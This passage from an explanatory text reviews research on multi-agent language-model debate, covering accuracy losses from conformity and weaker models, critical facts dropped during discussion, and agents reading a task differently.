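Weaker models can lower a panel's accuracy. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) tested different combinations of GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, the weakest of the three. Two copies of Llama and one of Mistral scored 51.8% on general-knowledge questions when they voted without discussion, and 43.6% after debating. Three copies of Llama fell less, from 61.6% to 57.8%. Overall, models changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. Telling them they would earn a payoff for every correct answer did not reduce the changes from right to wrong.

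Debate did raise the score of a panel with one copy of each model, from 57.8% to 63.4% on the same questions. But GPT-4o-mini alone scored 82.6%, so anyone with access to it would have done better to use it without the debate.

Copies of one model can also mislead each other. *The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) examined this by comparing three ways for ten copies of a small model to revise their answers before a vote. In debate, each copy read the other nine copies' responses. In *isolated self-correction*, it saw only its own previous answer. In the third condition, it read other copies' reasoning about unrelated problems.

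| Questions and model | Debate | Isolated self-correction | Unrelated reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5 7B | 58.8% | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| Mathematics, Ministral 3 8B | 20.7% | 48.3% | 31.3% |
| Mathematics, Llama 3.1 8B | 39.3% | 41.0% | 40.3% |
| Science and logic, Qwen2.5 7B | 60.7% | 66.7% | 65.0% |
| Science and logic, Ministral 3 8B | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% |
| Science and logic, Llama 3.1 8B | 45.0% | 47.7% | 43.7% |

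Isolated self-correction did better than debate in all six comparisons, though the gaps for Llama were not statistically significant. Debate also used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens. In five of the six comparisons, model copies did better after reading about unrelated problems than after reading about the problem they were solving.

Bertalanič and Fortuna blame conformity for much of this. On the science and logic questions, Qwen's copies adopted the previous round's most common answer 85.5% of the time. But that answer is often right, so following it can be reasonable. Final agreement was also high among copies that never saw each other (81.7%, compared with 90.1% after debate). The experiment may also underestimate the value of debate, because it cut each peer's reasoning to 140 tokens, so copies could not always check the full argument.

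More variety at the start doesn't by itself prevent conformity. Nilayam and colleagues gave three copies of Gemma different instructions and different amounts of randomness. At least one copy then started with the right answer on 70.0% of problems, compared with 67.8% for identical copies. But the varied copies' majority answer was never right on more than 63.7% of problems, while the identical copies' majority reached 67.9%. The varied copies were less accurate individually, and the others didn't adopt the right answers that variety added.

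### Facts that drop out of the discussion

An outsider may contribute a fact rather than an answer, as the general manager's assistant did when she recalled that three earlier training schemes had failed. Wan, Wu and colleagues (*The Deliberative Illusion*, 2026) tracked what happens to such facts. They broke the background to news stories and personal quarrels into short statements and had GPT-5 mark those whose omission could change someone's judgment. Each agent was a copy of the same model and got some of the facts and a starting opinion. After three rounds of discussion, a language model checked which facts still appeared in any agent's message.

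GPT-4.1 panels discussing the news lost the most, about 72% of these critical facts. Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5 panels lost between 22% and 38%, depending on the subject and on which models read which messages. The labels are open to dispute, since human annotators agreed with them only about 77% of the time. A fact can also drop out of a message because it is already agreed on and doesn't need repeating. Still, someone who reads only the final messages won't see it, and neither will a judge choosing between the panel's conclusion and another proposal.

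### Answering different questions

Agents may also disagree because they understand the task differently. Suppose the owner asks a panel to "deal with the slow lift". One agent may take this to mean shortening the wait, and another stopping the complaints. The useful next step would be to ask the owner which he meant.

The usual debate instructions don't encourage agents to say how they understood the question. Wynn and colleagues' prompt, which follows earlier work on debate, instead tells each agent to examine the solutions and give an updated answer. One agent may then adopt the other's answer without either mentioning that they understood the question differently. The two Qwen models in the fact-checking study disagreed about whether evidence that left out two men's names could support a claim about them. A debate might have brought them to the same verdict without establishing how strict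 the user wanted them to be.

If debate leads an agent to read the question differently and change its answer, scoring against an answer key would count the change as a correction or a new mistake, depending on which reading the key's author intended. An experimenter could learn more by having each agent write down the question it is answering before the first round and after the last.
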